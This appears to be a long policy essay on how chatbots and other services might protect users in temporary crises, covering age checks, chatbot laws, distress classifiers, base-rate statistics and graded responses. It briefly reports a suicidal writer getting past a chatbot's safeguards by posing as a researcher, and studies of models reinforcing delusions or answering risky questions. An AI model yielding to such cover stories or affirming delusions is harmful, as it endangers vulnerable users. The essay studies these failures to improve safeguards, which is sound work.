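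TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite mistake, with adults stuck in the teen version and reluctant to prove their age. Even a low error rate would affect many people, because adults greatly outnumber minors. If ChatGPT has 700 million adult users a week and the model misjudges 2% of them, 14 million adults end up in the teen version. OpenAI can catch more minors by having the model classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but it will then misjudge more adults unless the model improves. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, OpenAI admits that identity checks compromise adults' privacy but considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

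Teenagers leave the protected category on a fixed date, when they turn 18. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes a notice about a week before the teen protections end and a reminder when they do. The link to a parent's account also ends. A suicidal 17-year-old is no safer on the day she turns 18, but her parents will stop receiving safety notifications unless she agrees to link the accounts again. She can also turn on a filter for sensitive content, but this restores only part of the teen protections.

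Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, went further by announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day at first, and then to less. Families had sued the company after their children, including a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl, died by suicide.

An advantage of such a ban is that the company no longer relies on software to detect that a 14-year-old is in distress. It still has to know that the user is 14, and for this Character.AI relied on its own age model and outside checks, much as OpenAI does. The ban changed nothing for adults in a crisis. It also took away, at a few weeks' notice, chatbots that some lonely teenagers confided in, whether or not the chats were harming them.

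### The EU KIDS Act

On 17 September 2026 the European Commission proposed age rules for the whole EU. The stated aim of its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* is to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

*European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) describes the proposal's three age tiers for social media. Children under 13 could not have accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use a "mini account" inside a parent's account for up to an hour a day. From 15, they could open their own.

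The Commission chose to regulate the design of chatbots rather than set a minimum age for using them. The European Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16 for both AI companions and social media, or 13 with a parent's consent, according to *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that Article 14 covers both companions and general chatbots if minors can use them. Providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in chatbot automatically.

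Children's habits give some support to this choice. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but their parents' answers put the figure at 26%. Among users of that age, 14% said they confided in it. If parents don't know how often their children use chatbots, a minimum age that parents have to enforce will not work well.

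Article 14 would also stop chatbots from reusing information from a minor's earlier conversations by default, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day to a chatbot that doesn't draw on that conversation. The exception covers this case only if the provider can recognise which conversations matter for safety, so even a rule based on age needs a way to recognise a crisis.

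Minors can access nearly every general chatbot. A provider that cannot reliably tell who is under 18 may have to check everybody's age or apply the design limits to everybody. Applying the limits to everybody would also help the widow, because the chatbot would not tell her that it had missed her. The limit on memory would suit her less, since she might have to explain her husband's death again every night.

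The age checks have drawn strong criticism. Social networks and video platforms would have to verify the age of new users and estimate the age of existing users from details such as credit card information. Smalley reports that the Commission's own verification app stores no identity documents or biometric data. But Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, told Smalley that adults would need documents and a smartphone to prove their age, which would hurt people without identity papers. Euronews' *The EU wants to protect children online. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports a wider complaint that protection based on age alone may deepen the exclusion of disabled users and migrants. In *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, LaCasse reports CCIA's warning that such a large store of identity data and family links would attract criminals.

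Young people also get around such limits. Researchers working for the Australian government found that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 still had access to accounts on major platforms despite a national ban. That is a poor result for a ban, though the figure does not show how many had accounts before it began.

### What age rules get right, and whom they miss

Regulators can check whether a company broke an age rule by giving an account to a 12-year-old, but they could argue with the company for years about whether a user was in crisis on a given night. A date of birth also carries little stigma, because it doesn't reveal anything about a person's state of mind. And nobody has to remember to remove minors from the category, because they leave it when they grow up. A bereavement flag on a bank account is harder to check, carries more stigma, and stays in place until someone remembers to remove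 it.

Minors as a group also merit more care. OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in judging risk, controlling impulses, responding to peers and regulating emotions. Most minors have a parent or guardian with a legal duty to look after them, so there is usually somebody to contact. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, accepts that there is a developmental case for extra safeguards. It also finds that the scientific evidence on minors and chatbots is limited, and that both minors and adults have come to documented harm.

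Ambrose (2026) is more sceptical in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. Ambrose argues that lawmakers are copying age verification and blanket bans from social media, where they did not work, and should concentrate on parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The argument seems right about bans, which deprive many young people of a useful tool to protect a few. It is less convincing against milder default settings for teenagers, because a wrong prediction then does the user much less harm.

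The main limit of age rules is that most people in danger are adults. By JCOTS's count, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits as of November 2025, over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Even a perfect age check would have put only two of the five in a version for teenagers. MedCity News' *Faceless Advice, Real Consequences* describes another death, that of 29-year-old Sophie, which her mother, the writer Laura Reiley, made public in an essay. Sophie had told ChatGPT several times that she wanted to die. It urged her to reach out to someone, but nobody who could have stepped in learned of the danger.

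Five lawsuits are not a representative sample, and the courts have yet to test their allegations, but national statistics point the same way. Fewer than one in twenty people who die by suicide in the United States are under 18, and the rate is highest among those aged 85 and over. In England and Wales the rate has recently been highest in middle age, at around the widow's age. Chatbot users are younger than the population as a whole, so minors must make up a larger share of the users at risk than of all suicides. But on The Decoder's figure only about one in eight of ChatGPT's weekly users is a minor, and teenagers die by suicide less often than adults, so minors are very unlikely to be most of the users in danger.

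Lawmakers could add more categories. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a draft of China's rules on human-like AI that gave special protection to older users as well as minors. The widow, at 54, would probably not have been in either group.

### Protecting everyone who buys

Since 1984, the United States has protected bereaved customers without identifying them. Under the Funeral Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, a funeral home must give an itemised price list to anyone who asks in person about its goods, services or prices. It must also give prices over the telephone. Customers can choose individual items instead of a package, and the funeral home cannot refuse a casket bought elsewhere or charge a fee for handling it.

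People arranging a funeral need the rule because they are usually grieving, in a hurry and inexperienced. But the funeral director doesn't have to assess any of this. Someone planning their own funeral gets the same list as someone whose husband died yesterday, and neither has to explain why they want it.

Inspectors can also easily test whether companies follow a universal rule. In 2023, FTC staff posing as ordinary callers telephoned more than 250 funeral homes, and the agency then sent warning letters to 39. To test a safeguard that applies only to people in distress, an inspector has to imitate distress convincingly, and a company can object that the imitation was unrealistic.

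The Funeral Rule does less for people who cannot face comparing prices, such as a widow who accepts the first quotation. The FTC designed the rule for prices given on paper or by telephone. A similar British duty, in force since 2021, also requires funeral directors to put standard prices on their websites, so a friend or relative can compare them at home.

Cooling-off periods protect buyers after the purchase. Americans have three business days to cancel many sales made in their homes. In the EU and Britain, customers have 14 days to cancel most things they buy online, by telephone or on the doorstep, without giving a reason. Suppose a salesman persuades the widow, newly alone in the house, to sign up for a £3,000 alarm system. She can cancel it on the tenth day without mentioning her husband. If she lost the money to a scam instead, she would have to explain her grief to her bank's fraud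 team to get it back.

Fourteen days is much longer than the average suicidal peak in Coppersmith's study, but grief can impair someone's judgement for months. The widow usually cannot cancel an engraved headstone, because goods made to order are exempt. Gambling also falls outside these rules, so the site does not have to return a losing stake if she regrets the bet the next day.

Universal rules also burden people who do not need them. Shops that have to take back unwanted goods, for example, may raise their prices to cover the expense. Colin Camerer and other economists argued in 2003 that such a rule is justified if it greatly helps people who would otherwise make a serious mistake and does little harm to everyone else. Suppose one customer in a hundred is in a crisis, and a rule saves that customer £200. If the rule has no other costs, it is worth having as long as each of the other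 99 loses less than about £2. A rule requiring a price list easily passes this test, but a compulsory two-week wait before every funeral would not.

Protections for all chatbot users should also be judged by the burden they impose. JCOTS suggests that all users should get a reminder to take a break every two hours, a way to end a chat without manipulation, and a default version that flatters them less. These measures would take a few seconds from someone drafting a contract. A chatbot that refused to discuss death with anybody would burden nurses and novelists far more, as well as the widow herself when she needs to plan a funeral. Warnings are a small burden, but people who see them every day stop reading them, so they are a weak safeguard for someone who is exhausted.

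### Laws triggered by what a user says

Several chatbot laws now require a response to suicidal thoughts whatever the user's age. New York passed the first in 2025. Its law requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer the user to a crisis service. At the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, the companion must also tell the user that it is not human.

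California's SB 243, also from 2025, bases some protections on a user's current state of mind and others on a fixed category, minors. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer any user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct.

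From July 2027, California's operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including anything that identifies those users. The reports let the state see whether the safeguard is in use. Neither law requires operators to flag a user's account, so someone who mentions suicide in March can ask for a recipe in April and get it without any mention of the earlier conversation.

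JCOTS reports that 16 US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026 and that many of the bills followed California's model. Ten of the laws contained specific provisions for minors. Evidence about risk only partly explains this emphasis. Several states concentrated on minors because a White House order that discouraged states from regulating AI made an exception for child safety.

Bills in Congress rely more on age. The House of Representatives has passed one that would require chatbots to give crisis resources to minors, but would not require the same help for adults who typed the same words. Another, the GUARD Act, would as introduced have banned minors from AI companions and required age verification for companion accounts. A Senate committee replaced its text in May 2026 (U.S. Senate, *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures*, 2026).

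Many of the state laws apply to "companion" chatbots and exempt a long list of other services. JCOTS warns that the exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots. It cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a product marketed for companionship. JCOTS therefore recommends that Virginia cover all AI chatbots. This seems the better choice for people in a temporary crisis, since they are likely to turn to whatever they already have on their phones. The widow, for example, opened her chatbot to ask about pension forms.

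China's rules cover a wider range of signs. Five government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* explains that providers must identify signs of emotional distress and intervene in crises. They must also limit excessive use. Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) adds that the rules ban content that encourages suicide or induces an emotional dependence that could distort a user's real relationships, with stricter limits on content for minors. Just Security presents the rules as an example for the United States, where it says state laws concentrate on children and suicide prevention, and argues for treating emotional dependence as a risk at every age.

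A trigger as broad as "emotional distress" could cover the widow on nights when she is desolate but not suicidal. But the provider would then have to examine everyone's conversations more closely. Distress is also much more common than suicidal intent and harder to define, so more people will face an intervention they don't need. The Chinese rules leave out workplace assistants, customer service bots and other tools built for tasks, so they may again exclude the kind of chatbot she uses.

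All these laws depend on the user giving some sign of a crisis. People who fear the consequences may keep quiet, and so may those who have learned that certain words bring up a helpline number. A more drastic response gives people more reason to hide. The Chinese draft would have required a human operator to take over in suicide cases and notify a guardian or emergency contact. That might save someone who has nobody watching over them, but it might also lead others to say less.

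### Combining the designs for the widow

Universal rules should come first for most of what the widow buys. She can get a funeral price list and cancel the alarm system without telling anyone about her state of mind. Her gambling site could stop sending night-time bonus offers to any of its customers. She could also ask it to bar her, though this has the same weakness as the off switches in the proposed Digital Fairness Act.

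A bank can use state-based protection more safely than a chatbot can, because it does not have to guess whether a customer is bereaved. When one holder of a joint account dies, the bank needs proof of the death before it changes the account. A death certificate is as easy to check as a birth certificate, and it gives the bank a date from which to measure the period of protection. The bank can offer every customer who reports a death a named contact and more time for the forms, without judging how well each of them is coping. Those who don't need the offer can decline it. The bank will still miss people whose crisis comes without a certificate, such as someone whose partner has just left.

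Age rules add nothing for the widow, but they would help a 15-year-old boy who lost his father the same week. He should have the chatbot's teen settings before he says anything about the death, and if he says he wants to die, he should get the same response as the widow. If the age model misclassifies him as an adult, he loses the teen settings but should still get that response. The risk of such errors is a strong reason to make crisis protection, the most important safeguard, independent of age.

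The widow is hardest to protect when she is using the chatbot. Its provider can make it easy to leave and less flattering for everyone, but she needs more than that on a night when she writes that she cannot see the point of going on. The provider receives no death certificate, only her messages and the times she sends them, and most of the messages are about pension forms.

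## Recognising distress as it happens

A chatbot provider can look for signs of a crisis in what the widow says outright, what she hints at, how her conversations change over days or weeks, and when and how much she uses the service. Any of these signs can suggest a crisis that isn't there, and some people in real danger show almost none.

### Words, habits and silence

The clearest evidence of distress is a statement such as "I want to die", but even this can reflect a wide range of states. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a spectrum that runs from wishing to be dead without intending to act, through active thoughts, planning and intent, to an attempt. People can move along it in both directions within a single conversation. To find out where someone is, clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating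 Scale, a standard set of questions. A widow who says she wouldn't mind not waking up tomorrow needs a different response from one who has made a plan, but her first message may not show whether she has one.

Indirect language is harder to interpret. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a theory that people may come to want suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they don't belong. A mother who says "My daughter would have an easier life if she didn't have to ring me every night" could be expressing that she feels like a burden, without mentioning death, or she could simply be considerate.

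Sometimes the warning sign is a combination of facts. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a test in which a user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question whose answer could help someone plan a suicide. GPT-5 had been instructed to act as a therapist, but it simply answered the question. Other users hide their intentions. Saltz and Leibowicz cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by pretending to be a student doing research.

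Clinicians also ask about the past, because earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors they have. A chatbot usually has no information about these unless the user mentions them. The widow has no such history, so a system that relied heavily on it would too readily classify her as safe.

Behaviour can be evidence of distress even when a person's messages don't show it. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot as harms that can develop without a single unsafe message. A provider can see some of this in the length and timing of conversations. Gambling operators rely much more on behavioural markers of harm, such as chasing losses, because their customers rarely explain themselves.

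The time of day is a weak signal of distress. The sleep researcher Michael Perlis and colleagues calculated in 2016 that suicides in the United States were more than three times as frequent between midnight and six in the morning as the number of people awake would suggest. But the risk to any one person awake at those hours is still very small, and most people who use a chatbot at two in the morning are working a night shift, feeding a baby or just not sleeping. A system might reasonably take a worrying message a little more seriously at that hour, but the hour alone should not trigger anything.

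### Why single messages mislead

If the widow writes "I can't see the point of going on", she may mean living or filling in a pension form, and a detector that reads only that message can't distinguish the two. More dangerously, it could miss real distress if she says on Monday that she wants to be with her late husband and on Thursday asks a practical question that would be harmless from anyone else.

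OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to connect warning signs across a conversation and to use safety summaries to carry some of them into later ones. In internal tests built around difficult cases, safe responses on suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so the figures show progress but not how often the system still fails. A 50% improvement could mean going from 60% safe responses to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

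Long conversations are also hard because models tend to perform worse in them. Morrin cites an analysis of more than 200,000 simulated conversations that found poorer performance over several turns than in a single exchange. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, though it reported in October 2025 that its newest models stayed above 95% reliability in a set of difficult ones.

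Reading messages one at a time also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 5,000. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week has about a 1% chance of a false alarm each week. Over a year, about four in ten such users would have at least one.

More context does not always show whether someone is in distress. Morrin points out that two people can write nearly the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Morrin therefore wants researchers to study what happens to people after a conversation, including how they sleep and whether they accept help, and to link chats to health records where users consent. Without this evidence, developers can check whether a system agrees with people who read the transcript, but not whether those readers were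 right about the user.

### How a system arrives at a grade

The usual tool is a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories. Developers collect conversations, ask people to label them, often with clinical guidance, and train the classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier then scores each new message, perhaps together with the earlier ones. The company decides in advance what score triggers a response. It can set several thresholds, so that a moderate score makes the chatbot ask a question and a high one makes it show a crisis line.

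According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Anthropic runs a separate classifier of this kind alongside its chatbot Claude that displays a banner with crisis resources. The chatbot can also make the judgement itself, either because it was trained to respond to signs of distress or because it is instructed to assess the user before replying. A separate classifier is easier to test and adjust. The chatbot can take in more of the conversation, but after a long conversation its efforts to please the user may bias its judgement.

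The labels used to train a distress classifier are a weak point because experts disagree. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. They were rating replies rather than users' states, but recognising a crisis from text probably involves similar disagreements. A classifier trained on such judgements has no single right answer to learn in difficult cases.

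A good score is useful only if it leads to action. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the US non-profit Common Sense Media, describes tests in which testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced notifications. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026) ("OpenAI's first teen report"), citing Reuters. The delay doesn't explain the missing alerts on those accounts, but the tests cannot show whether the system missed the signs or detected them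 but had too high a threshold for sending an alert.

### Grief that sounds like danger

Bereaved people have ordinary reasons to talk about death. In the first six weeks after her husband's death, the widow may ask about the death certificate, the will and whether he suffered. A detector that reacts to the word "death" would flag nearly every conversation she has, though she would usually be in no danger.

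Even a wish to die can be part of ordinary grief. According to the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, thoughts of death in grief usually centre on the person who has died and perhaps on joining them, whereas in major depression they centre on ending one's own life because one feels worthless, undeserving of life or unable to cope with the pain. "I just want to be with him" fits the description of grief. "Everyone would be better off without me" is more worrying, although it doesn't mention death.

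The distinction cannot rule out danger. People can be grieving and depressed at once, and some who speak of joining a dead husband mean it literally. Widowed people also die by suicide more often than married people of the same age, especially soon after their spouse's death. A sensible system would treat bereavement as a likely explanation for talk about death, but not for a suicide plan, a goodbye message or a question about means of suicide.

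The simplest way to resolve an ambiguous message is to ask. If the widow writes that she wants to be with her husband, the chatbot can ask whether she misses him or is thinking of ending her life. Research reviews have found no sign that asking about suicide makes people more suicidal. Her answer will usually be better evidence than anything a classifier could infer from her earlier messages, though she may not tell the truth if she fears what will happen next.

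Grief can also resemble delusion. The Welsh doctor Dewi Rees interviewed 293 widowed people for a study published in 1971, and nearly half had sensed their dead spouse's presence or had a similar experience. Many found it comforting. A system that treated "I felt him in the room last night" as a symptom would misjudge many healthy people, though accepting every unusual belief could do serious harm.

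### Assessing distress before replying

If a model misses a crisis because it never considers the user's state, an obvious remedy is to make it consider that state before every reply. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* (2026). They created 30 fictional people based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and had another model write these people's messages. Distress rose over each 16-turn conversation, and the last four turns included thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming someone else.

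Every fictional person appeared in two versions, one only distressed and the other also deluded, for example believing that the AI was conscious or that they had a spiritual mission. The opening turns were the same in both, so the researchers could see how much the delusion changed the response to similar distress. They produced 4,200 conversations with six models and used another model to grade the replies, after checking its grades against human ones.

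The weaker models could recognise distress without acting on it. When researchers asked them to assess the user during the last four turns, the models rated distress as moderate in at least 88% of turns, with or without a delusion. Without that instruction, however, the delusion sharply reduced how often some of them directed the user to help. OLMo-3-7B, a small model with freely downloadable weights, did so at least once during those turns in 66% of the conversations without a delusion but only 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger of the two Llama models intervened more often when there was a delusion.

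The researchers then tried different instructions on the four open-weight models. In conversations without delusions, telling the models to assess distress first cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% (odds ratio 0.36). In conversations with a delusion, the estimated reduction was only about 3% (odds ratio 0.97). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each time a model accepts part of a delusion, it has more difficulty objecting later. A model that has spent ten turns agreeing that the user has a divine mission may treat self-harm as part of the mission.

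Having the model check for delusions and write itself advice on how to reply worked better, but the models were poor at detecting delusions. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of the turns that contained only distress, which would be a serious problem for bereaved people who describe sensing a dead spouse. OLMo missed 80% of the real delusions.

A fixed safety instruction, the same for every user, raised the odds that the model would direct someone to help by 71%, compared with 88% for assessing distress first. Its effect on harmful replies was smaller and statistically uncertain. This suggests that a company can get some of the benefit of detecting distress without classifying people.

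The study has clear limits. Its users were simulated, and they reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions soon diverged. Two of the four models that received the extra instructions date from 2024, and three of the four are small. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model that can name distress will respond to it safely, but they don't show how often today's leading chatbots fail with real people.

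### Grading vulnerability in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied real users, analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over a week in December 2025. They mainly examined whether the assistant might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions, but they also graded how vulnerable each user seemed.

| Grade | What it means |
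|---|---|
| None | Stable, with good judgement, adequate support and manageable stress |
| Mild | Some stress, but coping well and with support intact |
| Moderate | Acute distress, a major life disruption or impaired ability to make decisions |
| Severe | Severely impaired capacity, as in an acute crisis or immediate danger |

A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest. The researchers used software that groups similar conversations and describes the groups, so they could study patterns without reading people's chats.

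Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. They calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have some 300,000 such conversations daily. Severe cases often involved several problems at once, such as bereavement, illness, debt and abuse. The researchers examined 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability in more detail, and most contained no explicit sign of self-harm. A system that screens only for suicidal language would therefore miss many people who are vulnerable in other ways.

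The checks on the grading were encouraging but loose. Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a system that answered "mild" to everything would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". The first filter also lost about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. This matters little for estimating how common a problem is, but it would be a serious flaw in a system that has to find the individual person in danger.

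Users graded as more vulnerable were more likely to have conversations in which the assistant risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. This suggests that the grade captures something relevant to protecting them. But the same model graded both vulnerability and risk, so some of the link may come from how it grades emotional conversations.

The four grades measure how badly off someone seems but not how long they have been that way. Acute distress and a major life disruption can both count as moderate, and the researchers assessed each conversation on its own. The widow in her sixth week and a man who has been severely depressed for 20 years could therefore get the same grade. That may be enough to decide how to reply in that conversation. But a provider needs to know whether the problem is acute or chronic to decide if the safeguard should last a day, six months or as long as the person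 wants it. It will often have to ask.

### One crisis among hundreds of users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It called both figures initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share, but its number of users has grown. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million users a week. If the share stayed the same, that would be about 1.35 million people, but the share could have risen or fallen. Sharma and colleagues found growing signs of vulnerability in ratings that Claude users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether people were worse off, whether they were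 more willing to confide, or whether a different group of people was submitting ratings.

Accurate detection is difficult when so few users are in crisis. Suppose 0.15% of 1,000,000 weekly users, or 1,500 people, are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It correctly identifies 1,350 people and misses 150, but it also raises 9,985 false alarms among the other 998,500 users. Only about 12% of its 11,335 alarms are correct, a share called the detector's *positive predictive value*.

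The 90% and the 1% are assumptions chosen for the example, not measurements of any company's system. Changing them shows which matters more.

| Share of crises caught | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | People missed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| 99% | 1% | 1,485 | 9,985 | 15 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 150 | 57% |
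| 60% | 0.1% | 900 | about 1,000 | 600 | 47% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% makes most alarms correct, whereas catching nearly everyone in crisis hardly makes alarms more reliable. A developer can usually reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the detector will then miss more people who express themselves indirectly. The last row shows the likely result. OpenAI describes the same tradeoff and accepts some false alarms to find enough real cases.

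A false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be realistic for explicit statements. If OpenAI got its 0.15% simply by counting the users its system flagged, the system's false-alarm rate could not be much above 0.15%, even if every flag was a mistake. But that would measure how well the system finds certain words and meanings, which can also appear in a novelist's draft or a bitter joke, and which someone in crisis may never write. Detecting distress in general is harder, and a false-alarm rate of 1% or more seems plausible.

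There would be too many alarms for human reviewers to check. At 900 million users, the first row of the table implies about 10 million alarms a week. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is assigned to review. Software therefore has to make the first decision within minutes, though reviewers may be able to look at the most serious cases.

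### What psychiatry learned about risk scores

Psychiatrists have faced the same statistical problem for decades, even with far more information about each patient. In 2016, Matthew Large and colleagues combined 37 studies that sorted psychiatric patients by suicide risk. Only about 5% of patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide over an average of five years, and nearly half of the suicides were among patients in the lower-risk groups. A 2017 meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin and colleagues covered 365 studies from the previous 50 years. It found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time.

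More computing power has not solved the problem. Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed statistical and machine-learning models in 2019 and found that many had good overall accuracy, but in most of the models that predicted deaths, 1% or fewer of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. Because suicide is so rare, even a good model mostly flags people who will not die by suicide.

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the health service in England, tells staff not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. It also tells them not to use these tools to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. Staff should instead ask what the person needs and how to keep them safe.

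Saltz and Leibowicz report a similar debate among mental health specialists about whether to assign risk levels at all. Someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone labelled "high-risk" may still suffer from how institutions treat them after their distress has passed.

Chatbots still have reason to look for distress, because the clinical studies concern predictions of what people will do over months or years, while a chatbot mainly has to notice what someone is going through now. When the widow writes that she has decided to end her life, the chatbot can respond to that statement without estimating her chance of dying this year. The evidence is a strong reason not to store "high risk" on her account, and not to use a low score to withhold help from someone who asks for it.

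### How many false alarms are acceptable?

The best reply to the base-rate problem is that an alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response does little harm to people who are not in crisis. The first row of the table has about 7.4 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on all of them does more good than harm if the benefit to one person in crisis is more than 7.4 times the harm to one person who is not. A gentle question easily passes this test, because a nurse or novelist flagged by mistake loses a few seconds. Sending the police fails it, because in a city with a million users they would visit nearly 10,000 people a week who were not in crisis.

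This is a good reason to set several thresholds, with stronger evidence required for more intrusive responses. For example, a provider might accept 12% accuracy before asking a question but want far more than 57% before contacting a relative without permission.

But small harms add up when they keep affecting the same people. The calculation treats false alarms as evenly spread, but the widow will trigger far more than her share for as long as she talks about her husband. If a crisis number interrupts her every night, she may stop confiding in the chatbot. Once she has said that she misses him and isn't thinking of killing herself, the chatbot should take her answer into account for the rest of the conversation, while still responding to anything new. The harm from a false alarm also stays minor only if nothing is left on her account, because false flags can build up there long after the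 conversation that caused them.

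## Responding during the crisis and bringing in another person

A detector's alarm helps only if the chatbot, or the company that runs it, responds. Responses range from using a gentler tone, which the user may not notice, to sending an ambulance to her home. The table lists eight, roughly in order of how much they intrude on the user's life. The triggers are suggestions, not any company's published thresholds.

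| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost of a false alarm | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler tone, less flattery | Any hint of distress | Almost none, though it can sound patronising | Change back with the next message |
| Direct question about suicide | An ambiguous remark | A few seconds, perhaps some surprise | The user says no and the conversation goes on |
| Withholding dangerous details | A request for them after any sign of distress | A nurse or novelist gets a less complete answer | The user looks elsewhere or asks on another day |
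| Offering a helpline | A wish to die, or an unclear answer to the direct question | Annoyance, which grows with repetition | The user declines |
| Pausing a sale or a large irreversible decision | Acute distress and a lot at stake | A delay, sometimes a missed deadline | The user confirms after a short wait |
| Switching to a more careful model | Serious or continuing signs of distress | Less familiar replies, and lost trust if the switch is secret | Return to the usual model |
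| Alerting a person the user chose in advance | Suicidal intent or a plan, confirmed by a human reviewer | A frightened relative and an embarrassed user | Nobody can withdraw it, only explain it |
| Calling emergency services without consent | Clear signs that the user is about to act, or has begun, and won't call | A visit from strangers, possibly detention in hospital | Nobody can undo it |

As before, a response is justified when the good done by correct alarms outweighs the harm done by false ones, so each response has its own threshold. If *p* is the chance that the person is in crisis, *B* the good the response does if she is, and *C* the harm it does if she isn't, then *pB* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. This means *p* must exceed *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a false alarm does a hundredth as much harm as a correct one does good, a 1% chance of a crisis is enough. If the harm equals the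 benefit, the chance must be above 50%, and if the harm is three times the benefit, it must be above 75%.

Reversibility limits *C*. A user who can lift a pause on a purchase after ten minutes loses only those ten minutes, but she cannot undo a police visit by explaining herself. A reversible step also leaves time to collect better evidence, since she will often reply within a minute. *B* should include only the benefit a response adds beyond milder ones. If a direct question would have led the widow to ring her sister anyway, an alert to the sister adds little. Weak evidence therefore justifies only steps with a low *C* that are easy to reverse.

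Although death is irreversible, a tiny chance of suicide does not by itself justify sending the police, because doing so does not reliably save lives. An unwanted visit can also harm someone in crisis, which lowers *B*. And once people know that a chatbot may call the police, some of them may stop telling it the truth. The formula omits this harm because it falls on people who never set off an alarm.

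A chatbot needs little evidence to withhold dangerous details, but the user shouldn't be able to reverse that decision on the spot with a cover story like Django Ellenhorn's. The user loses little if the chatbot still answers the harmless part of the question. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to do this by giving a partial or general answer where full detail could be unsafe.

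### Two nights

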